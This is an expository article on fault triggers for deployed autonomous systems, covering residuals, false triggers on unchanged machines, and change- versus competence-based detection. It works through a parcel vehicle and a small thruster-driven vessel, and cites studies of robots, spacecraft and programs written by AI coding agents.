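# Fault detection for deployed autonomous systems: measuring false triggers on unchanged machines

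## What a fault trigger is and how it can go wrong

A fault trigger is a rule that checks the records of a working machine and signals when the model the machine acts on may no longer be good enough for the task. Engineers build these rules for spacecraft, aircraft, factory equipment and robots, and more recently for programs that AI agents write and leave running unattended. This work is part of fault detection, a branch of control engineering that draws heavily on statistics. A trigger can fire when nothing is wrong, or not fire when the machine is failing. Making one of these errors less likely usually makes the other more likely.

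### From records to repair

Suppose a small electric vehicle carries parcels around a warehouse. Its control program contains a model, in this case a short formula that uses the current speed and the motor command to predict the speed a tenth of a second later. The program uses this prediction to decide when to brake for a loading dock. The model has *competence* if it supports the task at a stated level of performance, such as 98 of every 100 parcels arriving on time. A formula that predicts speed badly on ice can therefore be competent in a warehouse that has no ice.

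The vehicle reports its wheel speed, motor current, position and battery temperature ten times a second. These measurements are its *telemetry*. The *command history* is a time-stamped record of the commands the program sent to the motors and brakes. The trigger uses both to produce a yes or a no, usually from the *residual*, which is the measured value minus the value the model predicted. A yes may lead to a *repair*, which is any change made to the model, the program or the controller in response. An engineer might enter a new friction value, which NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, would call a "model adjustment". Fitting new brake pads is maintenance and not a repair in this sense, though it may well be the better response.

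Machines need triggers because their models stay fixed while their hardware and surroundings change. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes most humanoid robots as running on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, while sensors drift, parts wear and new objects appear in rooms. The paper separates a fast loop, in which the robot acts with everything held fixed, from a slow loop, which updates the robot over hours to months. A trigger is one way to decide when the slow loop should run.

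Software that doesn't control a physical machine has the same loop. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied programs that AI agents write once and that then choose their own actions, with no agent watching each step. An alarm calls the agent back to investigate and revise the code. Without an alarm, the program can keep failing indefinitely, even if the agent could have fixed it in one session.

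### Anomaly, fault, change and task failure

Much confusion about false triggers starts with the loose use of terms such as "anomaly" and "fault". *Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*, by Schwabacher, Martin and colleagues, defines anomaly detection as detecting that new data differ from earlier data, and fault detection as detecting that something has failed, with a loss of function. By these definitions, an anomaly may or may not be a fault. The paper describes NASA's work on Ares I-X, an uncrewed test rocket that flew in October 2009. In the weeks before launch, the prototype monitored the hydraulics on the ground and the mechanism that steers the rocket by swivelling its nozzle.

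One of the prototype's tools had learned what normal data look like from seven Space Shuttle flights, and it scored new data by their distance from that record. During tests of the Ares I-X rocket in the assembly building, it flagged three periods as anomalous. The team traced one of them to the nozzle actuators, which had moved further than they ever did in the Shuttle data. Nothing was broken. The actuators could move further because technicians had left them unpinned in the first Ares I-X test, whereas in recent Shuttle tests they had always pinned them to the nozzle.

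Outside that project, definitions of "fault" vary. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), in its *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition. NASA's draft handbook defines it as the physical or logical cause that explains a failure, while NASA's software engineering handbook defines it as an undesired system state, which includes failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards.

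The usage that suits a trigger best comes from self-driving cars. In *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) a fault is a state of the system and a failure is an event, and a faulty system may still do its job, only less well. For the parcel vehicle, then:

- An anomaly is a stretch of telemetry unlike the telemetry on record.
- A change is a difference between the machine or its surroundings now and the conditions for which engineers built the model. New floor covering is a change.
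- A fault is a defect in the machine or its software. It may arise in service, like a dragging brake, or be there from the first day, like a wrong number in the formula.
- A task failure is performance below the stated level: parcels arrive late, or don't arrive.

Counting a detector's misses requires a numerical threshold for task failure. Cao and colleagues ran each program for ten episodes under each change and counted the result as a failure if the program's score fell below half the original. An independent evaluator scored the programs before anyone compared detectors.

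### Four cases

Whether something has changed and whether the task succeeds are separate questions, so a trigger can meet four situations.

| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Possible error: a false trigger | Possible error: a miss |
| Something has changed | Possible error: a needless signal | Possible error: a miss |

**An unchanged machine that works.** A vehicle with a full battery and a light load pulls away faster on Monday morning than it did on Friday evening. Both conditions are within its normal range, so if the trigger fires, that is a *false trigger*, the only error the trigger can make when the machine is unchanged and working. False triggers can also have causes unrelated to the machine's motion. Schwabacher and colleagues report that gaps in the data stream set off a few false alarms shortly before the Ares I-X launch. False triggers can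 also be frequent. Cao and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write programs for the arcade game Seaquest, along with checks on the programs' assumptions. Those checks raised alarms in 21% of 800 episodes in which nobody had altered the game.

A trigger can respond to a real change that needs no repair. For example, the warehouse lays rubber matting in one aisle. The vehicle slows a little sooner than the model predicts and the residual shifts, but every parcel still arrives on time. A trigger here is not false, because the machine's circumstances did change, but it still calls somebody out unnecessarily. The unpinned actuators belong in this group. So do some false alarms from another part of the Ares I-X prototype, which misidentified the rocket's stage of testing because the crew ran certain tests in a different order from the Shuttle's.

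The size of this problem depends on what the trigger looks for. Cao and colleagues built a general monitor from normal records. In three of their test domains, it alarmed in at most 3% of unchanged episodes, but in 52% to 69% of cases where the environment had changed and the program kept working. Tests on unchanged machines alone would have made it look excellent. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a robot failure monitor, whose false-alarm rate on successful runs in simulation was 8% to 9%, and 19% to 37% under compound drift. This evidence is weaker because failures also became more common under drift.

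Some changes make the task fail. For example, a vehicle's brake may wear until the vehicle stops half a metre beyond the dock and the parcels stay on board. The trigger should fire when this happens, and if it doesn't, the error is called a *miss*. A signal that comes only after the vehicle has hit a wall is little better than a miss.

Designers can easily build a trigger that misses faults without realizing it. One Codex program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the experimenters made the divers swim away, rescues fell to zero, but no alarm went off because the submarine never reached another diver and the check had nothing to test.

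A system can fail even when nothing has changed. One ramp in the warehouse is steeper than the formula allows for, so the vehicle has stalled on it since the day it arrived. Other failures happen by chance. Cao and colleagues set Codex programs to manage the capacity of a simulated online service, and the programs missed their target in about one hour in 16 although the environment had not changed. Models can also be defective from the start. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes robot world models, which predict what will follow from an action, that were poor at telling failure from success when their developers released them. The paper's repair made them better at this in simulation and on hardware.

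Failing to trigger here is also a miss, and a likely one, because a rule fitted to this vehicle's own runs will treat its stalls as normal. If every signal on an unchanged machine counts as a false trigger, then a signal on the ramp does too, even though the vehicle is stuck. A standard of failure relative to the machine's own past, such as half the original score, cannot identify a machine that performed badly from the start. Evaluators can avoid these problems by judging the task against an absolute standard, recording the outcome of every unchanged run, and listing signals on failed runs separately.

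### What a trigger may read

A trigger may read the command history and *public telemetry*, which is any telemetry the machine's operator can get in ordinary service. It may not read fault labels, a simulator's hidden parameters, the time a change occurred, or the evaluator's score.

Commands are on the permitted list because telemetry often makes no sense without them. *Online Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Vehicles* (Khalastchi, Kaminka and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft with ice on its wings. The control stick moves but the aircraft does not respond, so its roll and heading hold steady. Steady roll is normal when the stick is centred, so only the command shows that something is wrong. The Ares I-X team had the opposite problem, because their software had to infer some unrecorded steps from sensor data. Schwabacher and colleagues point out that if a rule takes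 a drop in pressure to mean that a technician has closed a valve, the software will mistake a leak for a valve closing.

The forbidden items exist only in a laboratory. Suppose the brake fails at minute five in every simulated test of the parcel vehicle. A trigger with access to a clock can learn to fire just after minute five and score perfectly without using any information about the brake. If a trigger reads the simulator's friction setting, its score also isn't evidence that it would work in deployment, because a real brake has no such variable to read.

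Testers may still use the information they withhold from the detector. Pesola, Kolcio and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Framework for Automated Spacecraft Fault Detection*, injected faults into a test bed that imitates a spacecraft's pointing system. Their detector received the test bed's telemetry and the same commands as the test bed. They scored its output against labels that were 0 before the injection and 1 after it. Cao and colleagues likewise never told a detector whether or when the environment had changed.

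A monitor can sometimes be trained on information it will not have in use. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) monitored a real robotic crane, slowing its motors to 75, 50, 25 or 0% of normal speed to imitate wear. They trained the monitor in simulation, where one network saw the true motor settings and a second learned to estimate the same information from past states and actions. Only the second runs on the crane. Training with the true settings is legitimate here because the finished monitor uses only information an operator would have, and because they tested it on hardware that has no hidden settings to leak.

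A trigger may use an outcome if the machine itself records it in service. For example, the parcel log from a scanner at the loading dock counts as telemetry, but a tally of correct deliveries that the tester compiles afterwards from video does not. Some tasks produce no such record. In one of the domains that Cao and colleagues studied, the program compiles a daily report and cannot check whether the report is right.

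### Why false triggers come first

Faults are rare, so a trigger runs almost entirely on healthy machines, and its owner will mostly see how it behaves on them. The parcel vehicle reports ten times a second, which gives a trigger 288,000 chances to fire in an eight-hour shift. If it errs on one in 100,000 of them, it still fires falsely about three times a shift. Khalastchi and colleagues warn that operators ignore a system with too many false positives, and where a signal starts a repair automatically, each false one puts a working model at risk. Measuring false triggers on unchanged machines is also practical, because unchanged runs are available before any fault is. The Ares I-X team had plenty of normal records and very little failure data. Nothing they modelled failed before the launch, so their fault detector had no correct detections and no misses, and they could count only false alarms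 in live operation. A low count is not enough by itself, since a trigger that never fires also has no false alarms.

### Where the methods come from

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit. For example, an expert decides that battery temperature should stay between two values, and software raises an alarm when it doesn't. Pesola and colleagues describe spacecraft ground systems that still often work this way. Specialists set the limits by hand from test data and earlier missions, and revise them as components age. A fixed limit is easy to understand, but it doesn't take context into account. No limit on altitude would catch a fault that Khalastchi and colleagues mention, in which an altimeter sticks at a plausible height while the satellite position shows the aircraft climbing.

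Model-based fault detection instead puts the limit on the residual, which checks whether the reading fits what the machine was doing a moment ago. Gertler published a survey of such methods in 1991, and the definitions in IFAC's list, including that of the residual, come from a 1997 article by Isermann and Ballé. This approach adds another source of false triggers, because any normal condition the model leaves out will look like a fault.

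Sequential testing developed separately, in the statistics of industrial inspection. E. S. Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) introduced the method now called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up small deviations in one direction instead of judging each reading alone, and fires when the total passes a limit, so it eventually detects a brake that loses a little grip every day. CUSUM is still used, with mixed results. When Cao and colleagues applied it to task progress in Seaquest, it missed 67% of 295 failures, while their general monitor, which tracked many more quantities, missed 3%.

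## Building the signal from telemetry and commands

A trigger needs a number that stays near zero while the model fits the machine and moves away from zero when it no longer does. The residual can serve as that number once an engineer has scaled it. Computing the residual is a simple subtraction. The difficulties are with the clocks and logs beforehand, and with deciding afterward how large a residual a healthy machine can produce.

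### One reading, worked by hand

The parcel vehicle, with its wheels, brakes and changing load, is awkward for hand arithmetic, so a simpler vehicle takes over from here. It moves in a straight line through still water, one thruster pushes it, and once a second it logs its speed in metres per second and its thrust command. Its model is

$$\text{next speed} = v + 0.5u - 0.25v$$

where $v$ is the current speed and $u$ is the thrust command, with 1 meaning full thrust. The thruster adds $0.5u$ in one second and drag takes away $0.25v$. At $v = 1.00$ and $u = 0.6$ the model predicts $1.00 + 0.30 - 0.25 = 1.05$. If the vehicle then measures 0.97, the residual is $0.97 - 1.05 = -0.08$.

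How unusual a residual of $-0.08$ is depends on how much the residuals vary when the vehicle is healthy. Suppose that on runs with no faults they have a standard deviation of 0.02, the *healthy spread*. Dividing the residual by this spread gives a score of $-0.08 / 0.02 = -4$. If healthy residuals follow a normal distribution, a score at least that far from zero, in either direction, occurs about once in 16,000 readings.

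A thruster that had lost 30% of its effect would add 0.21 instead of 0.30, and the prediction would be 0.96. The measured 0.97 is half a spread away from that. The residual also gives a rough estimate of the damage. A healthy thruster would have added 0.30, and the vehicle came up 0.08 short of the healthy prediction, so about 27% of the push is missing, give or take 7 percentage points (0.02 divided by 0.30).

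None of this proves that the thruster is weak. If weed around the hull raised the drag coefficient from 0.25 to 0.33, the reading would also be exactly 0.97. A second reading with the thruster off would distinguish the two causes, because a vehicle with a weak thruster would slow from 1.00 to 0.75, as a healthy one does, while a vehicle with weed around its hull would slow to 0.67.

### Lining up the clocks

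Sensors in real systems usually report at different rates and times, so their readings have to be put on a shared clock before any model can use them. A common solution is to step through the log at a fixed interval and take the latest value of each channel. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, recommend this because it uses no future readings and never creates an impossible value, such as a switch halfway between on and off.

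Carrying the last reading forward onto a regular time grid hides gaps in the data. Kotowski and colleagues give an example in which readings at 12, 14 and 38 seconds past the minute go onto a ten-second grid. At the 30-second mark, the grid shows a value that is 16 seconds old, with nothing to indicate its age. They warn that this can cause many false detections, but none of the 20 algorithms they shortlisted could handle uneven sampling without such a grid. On one of their two missions, the simpler algorithms produced what they call a massive number of false detections because of noise combined with varying sampling rates.

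For example, if the small vehicle starts from rest at $u = 0.6$, its speed over the first three seconds should be 0.30, 0.525 and 0.69. Suppose the second packet never arrives and the log repeats 0.30. The score for that second is about −11. The next prediction starts from the stale 0.30 and is too low, so the next score is about +8. One lost packet has produced two large residuals on a healthy machine. The remedy is to leave the missing reading blank and run the model twice from the last good one. A two-second prediction is less certain, so it needs a wider spread, which is 0.025 instead of 0.02 if the errors come from small independent pushes on the vehicle and not from the sensor.

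Delay is harder to spot. Suppose the log timestamps each command when the computer sends it, but the thruster responds a second later. The vehicle is cruising at 1.20 with $u = 0.6$ when the command rises to 0.8. The model predicts 1.30, the vehicle is still at 1.20, and the score is −5. When the command later drops back to 0.6, the score is +5. Between command changes the residuals look normal, so an engineer who checks the model only on long cruises won't find the problem. The engineer can find the delay by shifting the command log in time against the telemetry, on healthy runs with many command changes, and keeping the shift that gives the smallest residuals.

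### Why the commands have to be there

At $u = 0.6$ the vehicle settles at a speed of 1.20, where thrust and drag cancel. A detector without the command history might learn from hours of cruising to predict that the next speed will equal the current one. The table compares its scores with the full model's for three events that start from 1.20.

| Command | Next speed | Score from speed alone | Score using the command |
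|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (stop) | 0.90 | −15 | 0 |
| 0.6 (keep cruising) | 0.90 | −15 | −15 |
| 0.8 (speed up) | 1.20 | 0 | −5 |

Based on speed alone, the routine stop gets the same −15 as a real loss of speed at cruising thrust. As with the iced-up aircraft, the failure to speed up is detectable only if the signal includes the command.

Satellite operators have the same problem as the detector in the first row. Kotowski and colleagues' benchmark contains years of telemetry from two European Space Agency missions. It also includes a log of telecommands, the instructions that satellites carry out, with 821 types executed about 3.5 million times. Engineers marked the anomalies by hand and also marked "rare nominal events", which are unusual but planned changes such as commanded manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. On the second mission, 613 of the 644 marked events were planned, and standard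 detectors are likely to flag such events the first time they occur. A reset is nominal if it follows a command; otherwise it is an anomaly.

Adding the commands to the input did not solve this. Two of the learned detectors received the few telecommands that the team rated most valuable, 11 types on one mission and 4 on the other. Still, no detector in the benchmark could explicitly separate planned events from anomalies, and on the second mission none accurately identified the nine real anomalies in the full test set. This may be partly because each telecommand is encoded as a pulse one sample long, so a detector has to infer how long the effect lasts, whereas the vehicle's $u$ holds its level until the next command. The main results also don't compare one detector on the same channels with and without commands. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that commands are necessary than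 that any current method uses them well.

*Mithra*, an older method by Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley, used commands to sort telemetry. It looked for bugs in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, by learning normal behaviour from the unlabelled telemetry of 2,500 simulated drone missions. It split each log into one piece per command, then grouped similar pieces for each type of command. For the command to loiter at a place for a set time, it found two normal patterns, flying to the place first and staying put, and the manual describes both.

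Sorting by command type ignores the number given with the command. If a drone is told to climb to 4 metres but climbs to 10, the signal still looks like a normal take-off. Afzal and colleagues therefore added a channel for the commanded altitude minus the actual altitude, which should shrink to zero on every good take-off.

Mithra was tested on 233 missions with bugs and the same 233 missions on the unmodified software, and the test was repeated 20 times with different random seeds. It typically caught 56% of the buggy missions. Over all the repeats, it produced 902 false triggers in 4,660 verdicts on correct missions, or about 19%. Missions contained between five and six commands on average, and one flagged command was enough to flag the whole mission. Even so, 19% is far too many for a trigger that starts repairs.

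Commands also determine how precisely a reading measures a loss of thrust. At $u = 0.6$, one reading measures the loss to within about 7 percentage points. At $u = 0.1$, the thruster adds only 0.05, so the same spread of 0.02 makes the uncertainty 40 points, and one reading can't distinguish a 30% loss from noise.

### Predictors that learn

The small vehicle's model is a formula with two coefficients. Nobody can write a formula that simple for a robot dog on rough ground, so engineers train a neural network to predict the effects of the robot's actions.

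In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) built a trigger from such a network. They trained a controller and a world model together until both had settled. During operation, the world model repeatedly predicts the next 15 steps, and the software later compares the predictions with what happened. It averages the absolute error over the 15 steps and all the measured variables. It also averages the absolute error over those steps for the reward, a running score of how well the robot is doing its task. If either error lies more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot starts retraining.

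The trigger was tested on three machines. The first test halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated walking figure. The second used a simulated four-legged robot and cut the top speed of three motors in one leg by two-thirds. The last moved a controller from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale car. The trigger fired soon after the change each time, and most of the robots recovered.

They don't report how often the rule fires on unchanged machines. Even if the errors followed a perfect bell curve, 0.27% of healthy readings would fall outside the limit of three standard deviations, or about one every 18 seconds at the car's 20 readings a second. The rule can also miss an error that grows slowly enough, because the recent average moves with it.

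Refitting the model itself has a similar danger. Afzal and colleagues compared Mithra with AR-SI, an earlier method whose model resembles the vehicle's formula. AR-SI predicts the next state from the last ten states and the command, and it flags a run as faulty if any prediction error is more than six standard deviations from the mean. It needs no training runs because it fits its coefficients to the run it is checking. It typically caught 39% of the buggy drone missions. On a simulated race car its accuracy was 51.3%, about the same as random guessing, against 81.0% for Mithra. Afzal and colleagues point out that the car's faulty behavior was mostly smooth, while AR-SI catches only abrupt changes. Refitting probably made this worse, since a model fitted to a run with a weak thruster will treat the weak thruster as normal. It is safer to fit the model on healthy runs and then freeze it.

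### The healthy spread is not one number

A healthy vehicle's motion differs more from its model's predictions when it turns hard in churned-up water than when it moves slowly in a straight line. Dividing every residual by 0.02 wrongly assumes that the vehicle is equally predictable all the time.

Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes*, dealt with this on a real underwater vehicle with seven thrusters. They estimate the total force that the basic equations of motion can't explain, then subtract the amount that is normal for that kind of motion. To predict the normal amount, they trained a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, on more than 100,000 fault-free samples. They use that uncertainty as the spread, so the same residual can count for less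 in one kind of motion than in another.

The spread also has a part that changes only from day to day. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that plan from camera images with a frozen world model. It divides the model's error on a healthy robot into a part that varies from step to step, a part that stays constant through an episode, and a part that stays constant through a whole recording session. A detector cannot distinguish a constant error from a fault. Under the paper's assumptions about these errors, no amount of data from one session can reveal a fault smaller than the normal variation between sessions, unless the session includes some healthy running for comparison.

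For the small vehicle, suppose engineers measured the spread of 0.02 in a single afternoon. The next day the water is warmer, and every speed comes out 0.03 higher than predicted. Healthy scores now centre on +1.5 instead of zero. Calibration runs should therefore cover many days as well as many readings.

### Combining channels

Most machines report many channels, and their errors tend to move together. Let $r$ be the list of residuals at one moment and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of healthy residuals, which holds each channel's variance and the extent to which each pair of channels varies together. The *normalised squared residual* is

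$$q = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$$

With one channel, $q$ is the square of the score, or 16 in the worked example. With two, $q$ also depends on the covariance. Suppose the vehicle has two speed sensors whose healthy residuals have a correlation of 0.8, because small currents push both readings the same way. If both read two spreads high, $q$ is 4.4, which is unremarkable. If one reads two spreads high and the other two spreads low, $q$ is 40. Adding the squared scores without the covariance would give 8 in both cases and miss that the readings are off in opposite directions.

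If healthy residuals are jointly Gaussian with zero mean, and $\Sigma$ is correct, $q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per channel. This is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables, and published tables give the probability of exceeding any value. The sum of $q$ over $n$ readings of $d$ channels is also chi-squared, with $nd$ degrees of freedom, but only if the readings are also independent in time.

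Successive readings often aren't independent. On the warm day, for example, the score might stay at +1.5 for ten seconds. About one reading in seven is at least that far from zero. The ten squared scores add up to 22.5, and by the chi-squared table a sum that large should occur about once in 80 tries. The table applies only to independent readings, but these ten are one piece of evidence repeated.

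If the errors have zero mean and the correct covariance, $q$ averages $d$ whatever the shape of their distribution, so checking the average doesn't show how often large values occur. Li and colleagues had this problem with their own test statistic, which should follow a chi-squared distribution over long windows. Because the world model's errors were not independent, healthy values were too large, and the team divided them by a constant fitted on healthy runs. That corrects the average, but they show that the upper tail stays heavier than that of the chi-squared distribution. Alarm limits lie in the upper tail, which is a reason to take them from healthy runs, as "Setting the threshold" explains.

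Simpler ways to combine channels each have a drawback. Domberg and Schildbach took a plain average of the prediction errors across channels. When they put socks on the rear wheels of their model car, it sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by around 20%, but the average error barely changed. The error for angular velocity, how fast the car was turning, had a clear peak, but averaging it with the other channels hid it.

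Checking each channel separately avoids this but makes a false trigger more likely. The first mission in the European Space Agency benchmark has 58 monitored channels. If they were independent and Gaussian, at least one would be more than three standard deviations from its mean in about 14% of healthy samples. Kotowski and colleagues found that precision, the share of detections that were real, dropped sharply when they trained one of their detectors on all the channels instead of a few.

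If engineers know which faults they are looking for, they can do better by measuring how far the residual extends in the direction each fault would push it. The earlier estimate of a 27% loss of thrust applied this calculation to one channel and one reading. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos apply it to each horizontal thruster over a three-second window, and Li and colleagues apply it to rotations and changes of scale in a robot's movements.

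The gain can be large when there are many channels. On their weakest faults, Li and colleagues found that the total squared residual scored between 0.44 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of faulty from healthy windows. Their directional score beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every method was already near 1. They also note that a weakened actuator can lower the total, because the model's errors are smaller when the robot moves less. The directional score may not respond to an unlisted fault, so they suggest separately checking the part of the residual that the listed faults can't explain.

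### Channels that share a mistake

More channels help only if they don't all fail together. Li and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with one fixed camera and another on its wrist. They introduced a 10-degree offset at the base joint, at the point where commands reach the motor. The joint sensors did not register the offset, but the arm's reach was off by 36 to 38 mm.

Each camera had a world model trained on images from the healthy arm. Comparing the wrist camera's predicted and actual views gave an estimated rotation of 10.1 degrees. Correcting the commands by this estimate cut the error to between 3.0 and 5.5 mm, about as much as the healthy arm varies when it repeats a movement.

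If a joint's command and its sensor use the same zero point, an error in that zero point shifts both equally, and the difference between them doesn't change. Adding sensors that use the same zero point wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all be wrong by the same amount. A camera could reveal it because it measures the arm's position in the room without relying on the joint's zero point.

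The small vehicle could have the same blind spot. A sensor that counts propeller turns will confirm that the thruster is obeying its commands even if half of each blade has broken off, but a sonar that measures speed over the bottom would show the loss of speed. Independent channels can also fail, though. If somebody knocks the camera bracket, the pictures may look much as they would if the arm had turned, and if there are only two channels and they disagree, a trigger can't determine which one is wrong.

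### Limits, loads and unfamiliar conditions

Even with clean data and a good spread, effects that the model omits still cause errors. *Saturation* is the easiest to correct. If the controller commands $u = 1.2$ on the small vehicle, the thruster can give only 1.0. The model predicts a push of 0.60 but the thruster delivers 0.50, so the score is −5 every time the vehicle accelerates hard. Applying the same limit to the command before predicting removes the error, and Li and colleagues build this limit into their predictions.

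Actuators can also respond differently to small commands. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos measured how much force their thrusters produced for each command and fitted separate curves for forward and reverse, with a dead band around zero where small commands produce no thrust. Feeding measured thrust into the model instead of the command would avoid the need for these curves, but it would also hide a weak thruster, because the model would already account for the lost thrust and leave no residual.

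An extra load is harder because it is a real change. If the small vehicle tows a sampling net that raises its drag coefficient from 0.25 to 0.30, its score at 1.20 drops to −3 and stays near −3 until the speed changes. When the operators know about the net, it is best to give the model a second drag value and record when the net is deployed.

The missing force is often unknown. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos replayed a recording in which one thruster dropped to a quarter of its effectiveness partway through, this time without the learned correction and with a fixed spread. The signals for several thrusters crossed the alarm limit before the fault began. Raising the limit would not have helped much, because the false signals were about as large as the real one. The replay covers only one run and removed both the correction and the varying spread, so it doesn't show which of the two had prevented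 the false alarms.

Operating conditions that were absent from the fitting data cause the same problem. Drag grows faster than speed, so a linear formula fitted to slow runs will predict too high a speed on a fast one. When Domberg and Schildbach moved their controller from simulation to the real car, the prediction errors surged immediately, even though the car wasn't broken. Mithra treats rarity itself as a fault. It marks a new run as erroneous if the nearest group contains fewer than five training runs.

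A Gaussian process usually becomes more uncertain far from its training data, so the scores shrink and the trigger rarely fires. This prevents false triggers in unfamiliar conditions, but the lack of a trigger there is poor evidence that the machine is healthy. Engineers can identify these cases by recording the range of speeds and commands in the fitting data and marking every later reading outside it.

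## Choosing what should set off the trigger: any change, or failure at the task

When the small vehicle tows its sampling net, its score drops to −3 and stays there, but the vehicle can still finish its survey on time. A *change trigger*, which detects departures from normal records, should fire in this case, but a *competence trigger*, which detects failure at the task, should not. The two triggers need different data and produce different errors, so an engineer has to choose between them, or decide how to combine them, before setting any threshold.

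A change trigger needs only records of healthy running, so an engineer can build one before anybody has agreed on what counts as a late parcel. It can also fire before the parcel vehicle fails at its task, since a worn brake may lengthen the vehicle's stopping distance for weeks before it first overshoots a dock.

A competence trigger needs an outcome that the machine can measure during operation, a stated level of performance, and enough attempts to judge whether the machine meets it. For example, one late parcel means little if 2 in every 100 are normally late. The trigger also fires only after some attempts have failed, so it can't prevent a collision if that is the first failure.

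### Both kinds of trigger on the same failures

Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, using games and software services. These programs had no worn bearings or noisy speed sensors, so the study's error rates may not carry over to a vehicle.

Agents built on seven AI models wrote the programs, and the main results come from Codex. The tasks came from five domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, the simulated online service, and AppWorld, a set of application interfaces that a program uses to compile a daily report. The researchers froze each finished program and ran it in altered versions of its environment. Isolated Codex sessions that saw neither the programs nor their results wrote all but nine of the alterations. The researchers kept an alteration only if they had evidence that the task could still be done.

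Some alterations caused no failures. When each server could handle 35 requests per step instead of 50, all seven Codex programs kept at least half of their original score. Others were severe. All 40 Seaquest programs failed when the submarine's torpedoes also destroyed the divers it was supposed to rescue.

A failure again meant a score below half the original. Chance can't explain many of these failures, because when the researchers compared different sets of unchanged Seaquest episodes, no program fell below half in any of 480 comparisons. Moving the cut-off to 0.3 or 0.7 of the original score changed the results little.

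Every detector then received the same records. The *general monitor* was a change trigger. It learned from 20 normal episodes of each program how often each kind of object moved, appeared or vanished, how each number changed, and how many successes to expect by each point in an episode. It fired when a later episode fell outside those ranges. The *outcome rule* was a competence trigger, which fired at the end of an episode if the success count was below half the program's normal average. Some programs also contained checks that their authors had written.

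The table gives the results for Codex programs that contained such checks. Each cell lists Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service, in that order.

| Detector | Failures missed | Fired on changed cases where the program still worked | Fired on unchanged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General monitor | 5%, 18%, 0% | 69%, 58%, 52% | 3%, 2%, 0% |
| Outcome rule | 7%, 9%, 8% | 11%, 0%, 0% | 5%, 3%, 0% |
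| Programs' own checks | 52%, 55%, 64% | 23%, 8%, 13% | 21%, 0%, 0% |

The last column counts single episodes, while the other two count cases (one program under one change). A case counts only if the detector fired in at least five of its ten episodes. The general monitor's results on unchanged and harmlessly changed programs therefore differ even more than they seem to. If the monitor fired independently in 3% of episodes, it would reach five out of ten in only about five cases per million.

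The outcome rule has a built-in advantage because it measures almost the same thing the researchers used to define failure. Its good result mainly shows that a single episode is usually enough to reveal a halved score in these domains. The researchers added the rule after reviewers of an earlier version asked for it, but they settled its definition before computing any results.

A signal's usefulness depends on what share of changes are harmful. If 1 change in 20 makes the program fail, then at the Seaquest rates about 7% of the changes that set off the general monitor would be harmful, compared with about 31% for the outcome rule. In a warehouse where people are always moving racks and repainting floors, most of the general monitor's signals would come from harmless changes.

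Neither detector worked everywhere. In Craftax, the general monitor fired on 68% of unchanged days, which made it useless there. In AppWorld, it missed 61% of failures because the changes affected formats and nested data that it didn't record. The outcome rule couldn't run in AppWorld because a program there can't check whether its report is correct.

The failures were also concentrated in a few changes. In Seaquest, 5 of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures, so a different set of changes could give quite different miss rates.

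### Checks that the program's author writes

The programs' own checks did badly for a reason that applies to hand-written checks on any machine. The author was instructed to identify each condition that a rule relied on and attach a check to it. At every step, the check recorded a confirmation, a contradiction or nothing. It raised an alarm once it had recorded at least three contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations.

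Changing that limit didn't fix the Seaquest checks, because ordinary play also produced contradictions. An alarm that went off at the first contradiction, regardless of confirmations, would have missed only 11% of failures but would have gone off in 79% of unchanged episodes.

Recording how often each check had something to test helped much more. In the earlier example of divers that swim away, the check on picking up divers had nothing to test, so its count of confirmations fell to zero. Cao and colleagues learned normal ranges for both counts from 20 reference episodes. With these ranges, the checks missed 15% of Seaquest failures and fired on 4% of unchanged episodes. The settings were chosen on the same data, which makes these results look better than they should. On Codex programs not used to choose the settings, the checks missed between 11% and 20% of failures, and on other models'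 programs for the online service they missed 48%.

Recording more quantities also helped, even without knowing what would change. When the team added 32 randomly chosen statistics to the Seaquest checks, misses fell from 52% to 4%. A standard inequality explains why coverage matters so much:

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{failing}) \le P(\text{fires} \mid \text{healthy}) + \mathrm{TV}$$

The total variation distance (TV) between the records of healthy and failing runs is the largest difference in the probability of any one event in the records between the two kinds of run. If TV is 0.3, a trigger that fires on 1% of healthy runs can catch at most 31% of failing ones, whatever rule it uses. Catching more at the same false-trigger rate would require different records.

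Adding one paragraph to Codex's instructions reduced missed failures on new Seaquest programs from 69% to 6%. The paragraph explained that the program would run alone, that only a broken check could call the author back, and that an alarm in the unchanged game would call the author back needlessly. All 16 programs written with this paragraph included a deadline for progress, such as a limit on the time between full deliveries of divers, while none of the standard programs had one. Without these deadlines, the 16 programs would have missed 70% of failures.

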